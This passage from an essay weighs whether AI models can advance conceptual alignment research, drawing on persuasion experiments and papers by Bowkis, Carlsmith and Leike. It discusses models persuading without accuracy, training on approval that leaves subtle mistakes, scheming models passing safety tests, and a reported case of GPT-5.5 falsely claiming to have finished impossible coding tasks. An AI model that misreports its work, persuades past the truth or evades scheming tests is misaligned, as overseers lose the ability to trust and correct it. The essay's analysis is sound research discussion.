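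- A clear restatement of the team's own notes on its two explanations, the change of character and the side effect of the fine-tuning method.
- The objection that both explanations predict the same outcome in the planned experiment. An old forum post has already made this point about a similar experiment.
- An objection that nobody has raised before, which is that the character explanation can't be tested because any bad behaviour would fit some bad character. This objection fails. The team has a particular character in mind, someone who harms users, and that rules some behaviour out.
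- A new distinction between a model that aims to harm users and a model that has come to assume users want harmful answers. This one holds up, because the two should behave differently when a user plainly asks for safe code.

| Output | Removes a confusion | Survives criticism | Changes a design | Others take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear restatement | For some readers | Yes, but it claims nothing new | Seldom | Perhaps, as a summary |
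| Objection already in print | For the team | Yes | Yes | Depends on the old post |
| New objection that fails | Perhaps, while the team answers it | No | Possibly | Possibly, until someone refutes it |
| New distinction that holds | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone tests it | Perhaps not for years |

The objection from the forum post advances the team's understanding and saves it three weeks, but it doesn't advance the field's. This does no harm unless the team mistakes the objection for a new one, as happened with the Erdős problems.

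A failed objection may improve an experiment more than a correct but minor one, because to answer it the team has to write down which behaviour would count against the character explanation. But the team could also believe the failed objection and abandon a good experiment. A change of design therefore shows that an argument had an effect, but not that it improved the experiment.

Uptake is probably the least reliable test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Physicists widely accepted the aether despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Uptake can also come too late to help someone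 judge the work now.

Whether a claim survives criticism depends on who the critics are and how definite the claim is. A vague claim can survive for years because nobody can work out what would refute it.

A team can at least measure whether a new definition removes a confusion. Two members could independently sort 50 of the fine-tuned model's bad answers into "misaligned" and "careless", then do it again with the new definition. If they agreed on 30 answers before and 45 afterwards, the definition has made them more consistent. But they would agree on all 50 under a silly definition, such as one that counted any answer longer than a hundred words as "misaligned". So the exercise is informative only if the definition also survives criticism.

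### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic about the minority view can accept that models write clear restatements and raise useful objections, yet doubt that this amounts to much conceptual progress.

1. Developers train models partly on what people approve of.
2. People tend to approve of fluent, well-stocked arguments whether or not they are correct.
3. Conceptual work has no independent check that would expose the difference.
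4. Therefore more model-written argument can raise confidence without raising understanding.

The first premise is true but incomplete, because developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can mark the answer. Bowkis and colleagues think that good performance on tasks no program can mark, such as writing, comes mainly from training with human feedback or with a model's criticism of its own work. They call tasks "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, and "fuzzy" if there are no clear criteria. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, most people can recognize a picture of a bus even though they can't define exactly what makes it one.

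Bowkis and colleagues put writing in this easier group because readers can reliably judge whether prose is good. Readers find it much harder to judge whether an argument about misalignment is sound. So good prose in a model's argument is evidence that training taught the model to write well, but very little evidence that it taught the model to argue soundly.

### Persuasion without accuracy

Research on persuasion offers the best support for the premise about approval. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again.

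The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted for the statements they expected to argue most persuasively and did about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved participants' opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

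The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

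Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. This is worrying for people who use models for conceptual work, because feeling that they have learned something is often their only sign of progress at the time.

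Persuasive success was never going to be evidence of truth in this experiment, since the persuaders argued for statements chosen for being easy to argue. The same can hold when a model picks its own side. Take some invented figures in which half of a model's objections are sound, and the insecure-code team finds 80% of the sound ones convincing but also 70% of the unsound ones. The share of convincing objections that are sound is then

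(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 53%.

The team has learned almost nothing from being convinced, because the objection had a 50% chance of being sound before anyone read it. If a more persuasive model led the team to accept 95% of sound objections and 90% of unsound ones, the share of accepted objections that were sound would fall to 51%. If the team instead accepted 80% of sound objections and only 20% of unsound ones, that share would rise to 80%. The result depends on how well the team can reject unsound objections, and a more persuasive writer can make that harder.

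The persuasion results may not apply directly to research. The participants were members of the public discussing policy, not specialists reading about their own subject. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). The models were also instructed to persuade, whereas a researcher usually asks for criticism, and some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

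The results don't quite show that more fluent arguments win more approval, either. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce the systems' lead. Making many specific claims seems to have mattered more than polished prose. The insecure-code team might therefore ask for one objection at a time, in a few sentences, so that members can examine it properly.

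Much of the effect also wore off. Among participants the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Earlier experiments bear more directly on training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, some with extra training to make them persuasive, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different prompts by as much as 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The result shows that an audience's response can improve while accuracy gets worse. However, training a model to persuade people about politics differs from training it on researchers'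 ratings, and a developer can also reward accuracy.

### Why thinking about it is a weak check

The premise that conceptual work lacks an independent check comes closest to Carlsmith's own position. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a single number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary science has fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting or how to interpret its result, but researchers have still made clear progress on them. Carlsmith credits this progress to repeated contact with experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof.

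He also thinks fields get weaker where these are scarce. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists find it hard to settle disputes about theories that make no testable predictions. Philosophy and futurism are the most extreme cases, because people don't find out the right answer after they finish arguing.

A reader can make up for some of this by considering where an argument came from. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a researcher who reads a colleague's essay often knows that the colleague was honestly trying to get the answer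 right. She may be much less sure of this with a model, so she has to rely more on her judgement of the text.

Fluency is more misleading in a model's writing than in a person's. A clear, well-organised essay used to be modest evidence that its author had thought about the subject for some time, because such essays are hard to write otherwise, but a model can produce one in seconds on either side of a question.

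Carlsmith sees the aim as getting models to do conceptual research as well as the best people do, which is easier than checking whether their conclusions are true. He thinks automated empirical research could help a great deal by testing methods of evaluation, and he suggests several experiments.

- Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who fail to notice them, and test whether help from AI improves their judgement.
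- They could keep recent results in a field such as string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce those results.
- They could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it to forecast what happened next.

Researchers can also study how models generalise. If they can mark problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train a model on the easiest problems and see how well it does at the next level. Good results are some evidence that the model will also do well at the level nobody can mark. Carlsmith also hopes for better ways of finding out what a model is trying to do, which would give readers some of the evidence about models that they have about human colleagues.

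The planted-mistakes experiment seems especially practical, and it would test the sceptic's argument directly by measuring how often readers accept well-written but unsound arguments. Its weakness is that philosophers would have to invent the mistakes, and a method that catches those may miss the ones models make on their own. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy and futurism than elsewhere, because true answers are harder to get and experts agree less about which work is best.

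### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research is full of mistakes too, but they argue that mistakes in AI-generated alignment research will be harder to find, and give five reasons.

If a model is trained on reviewers' approval and they reward work that looks correct, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 90% of obvious mistakes and 20% of subtle ones. Training could then remove most of the obvious mistakes from a batch of research and leave most of the subtle ones.

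| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share caught | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on approval | 40 | 10 | 76% | 12 |
| After, with as many subtle mistakes | 10 | 10 | 55% | 9 |
| After, with twice as many subtle mistakes | 10 | 20 | 43% | 17 |

In both of the lower rows, reviewers catch far fewer problems, and a smaller share of those that exist. But the research becomes more reliable in one row and less reliable in the other. Training on approval clearly makes a clean review less informative. Whether it also leaves more mistakes in the finished work depends on whether it creates new, subtle ones, which we can't determine from the argument alone.

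Models may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers don't look for these. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file with "scheming_test" in its name, so the model under test can see that it is being tested for scheming. Reviewers may have so much material to read that they check it less carefully or miss connections between pieces of research. Eventually the arguments may depend on concepts that people can't understand.

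The remaining reason is that AI outputs are correlated. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This matters most when someone has to combine many results into an overall safety assessment. For Bowkis and colleagues, this is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. They give a hypothetical example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

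Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Before reading any papers, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes and that a scheming model passes half the time. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the odds of scheming fall to

0.25 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.00024,

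or a probability of about 0.02%.

If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming model would then pass every test, the chance that a scheming model passes all ten is 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101. The odds of scheming then fall only to 0.25 × 0.101 ≈ 0.025, a probability of about 2.5%. That is a hundred times higher than the developer would estimate by treating the papers as independent. More papers of the same kind can't bring it below about 2.4%, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the chance that the theory is wrong, so one good argument about whether the theory is right would be more useful than a thousand further tests.

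The insecure-code team could make the same mistake on a small scale. If it asks ten copies of a model whether its measure of misalignment makes sense and gets ten yes answers, it learns little more than it would from asking two or three.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't count on this, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They describe two unproven ways of training models to do better. Developers could train models on related tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break hard judgements into smaller ones that people can check. Developers would then have to combine the smaller judgements, and existing methods don't deal well with uncertain judgements that depend on one another.

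It is hard to say how much weight this deserves, because the paper is itself a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss mistakes in AI research. Most of its examples are mistakes that people caught. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The experts in the shadow evaluations also rejected the agents' papers. The argument is more convincing for models better than today's and for reviewers who know less than those experts.

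### A more hopeful plan

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic about much the same facts. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said one reason for optimism is that many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to do. The Stanford studies of research ideas complicate this argument, because evaluating an idea was much quicker than writing one, but the evaluations were not accurate.

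In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) classes automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task. He concedes that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

Even so, he doesn't think developers have to solve this problem first. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example with "performance gap recovered", the metric that Anthropic's agents improved in April. Elsewhere, they could write detailed marking criteria and revise them until models find them hard to exploit. If models lack research taste, a sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing, researchers could train them on examples of it. Or they could let models try many things, then filter the findings and repeat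 the most interesting ones. The goal is a model that is as good at alignment research as people and more trustworthy, so that it could then work on aligning superintelligence.

Leike adds that judgements of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If that fraction were 5% and models did everything else instantly, the team could work up to 20 times faster without any help on taste. This is reasonable as a claim about speed, but a decision that takes an hour can determine whether the next month of work is useful. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed mainly because of such decisions. Filtering many findings also requires someone, or some program, to recognise the good ones.

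One item in the essay supports the minority. Claude models from 3.7 Sonnet onward have passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses. Expert judgement of research ideas is better evidence than public approval, but an interviewer rates ideas before anyone has tried them. Most of Leike's other examples of work that Claude has taken over are tasks such as writing code, running standard training jobs and reading transcripts, as the majority would predict.

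The most detailed criticism came from Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, in a comment on the essay. He argues that science is reliable because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field relying on one model or a few similar ones would lose this protection. He adds that fuzzy judgements occur throughout the work, not just at a few stages where someone could check them. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of them, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention. He also expects the problem to get worse as models go beyond what people can do, because there will be fewer human examples to learn from.

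Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice shared mistakes and instruct models to avoid them. He thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much, and that a developer aiming only for human-level research can collect examples from human researchers. But he called models' performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of the plan.

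Another commenter doubted that the "performance gap recovered" metric reflects the hard problem researchers are trying to study. Measuring progress still requires conceptual judgement, because someone has to decide whether the measure is good. Leike's plan works best where people have already made that decision correctly, and there it mostly speeds up empirical work.

### What defenders can say

Defenders of the minority view have good replies to the sceptic, though each answers a different part of the argument.

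Criticism doesn't have to be original to help. A researcher has read only part of the literature and remembers less of it, so an objection that is old to the field may still be new to her. It also doesn't matter how the model came up with the objection. She can check for herself whether a counterexample fits a definition, whereas if the model asserts that the definition is sound, she has to decide whether to trust the model.

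This reply is compatible with the premises about training and approval, but it shows that the premise about a missing check is too broad, because some conceptual claims are hard to think of but fairly easy to check. It also shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, since a model trained entirely on approval could still improve understanding if its readers check its output. Some readers evidently do, including the theorists in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, who rejected nearly all of a model's new ideas.

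The reply is much weaker when an argument takes longer to check than to read. A counterexample takes a minute to check, but confirming that a 30-page framework for thinking about agency is the right one takes longer and may be impossible.

Defenders can also point out that human conceptual work has the same weakness. People write essays that their colleagues will approve of, and fields without experiments have followed bad ideas for decades. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says he can hardly imagine an experiment that would help his research on powerful agents that don't exist yet. He believes the answers are already contained in what researchers know, much as axioms determine whether a conjecture is true. He wants to follow the example of the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 by thinking rather than experimenting.

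One reader argued that elegant ideas seem to succeed because of a selection effect, since people remember the few that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that didn't. The reader added that computation may be unusually easy to define neatly. Another reader listed conceptual advances that held up, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, and noted that most experiments are forgotten too. The first reader answered that such ideas succeeded only because scientists tested and corrected them.

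Both readers have a point. Einstein's ideas were an advance before anyone tested them, but nobody could be sure of that until later. Turing's case supports Altair less than it seems to, because other mathematicians could check the proofs, and by Carlsmith's definition Turing's work wasn't conceptual research.

The comparison with people seriously weakens the premise about a missing check, at least as a complaint about models in particular. Anyone who rejects model-written philosophy solely because no experiment can test it should also reject most human philosophy. The sceptic can still say that people write slowly and disagree with each other. A theorist who publishes five essays a year gives her critics time to respond, and those critics have different teachers and blind spots. Copies of one model can write five hundred essays in a day that all share an assumption. A lab could reduce this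 problem by using models from several developers and limiting how much they write, although those models will have learned from much of the same text.

The last reply is that people can agree fairly well about the quality of arguments even when they disagree about the conclusions. Carlsmith thinks that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which objections are forceful, and the raters for the Conceptual Reasoning Index settled most of their large disagreements by discussion. This counts against the premise that people approve of arguments because they are fluent. Hurried readers may do this, but developers can train models on the ratings of people who spent ten minutes on each objection and then argued about it.

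The raters' agreement also partly answers the premise about a missing check, since several careful readers are a better check than one. But agreement can come from a shared mistake, as it did among the physicists who believed in the aether. The raters were also judging only short objections to short texts. A new framework, or a safety assessment that draws on hundreds of papers, requires many such judgements and another about how they fit together, and nobody has shown that experts agree nearly as well about that.
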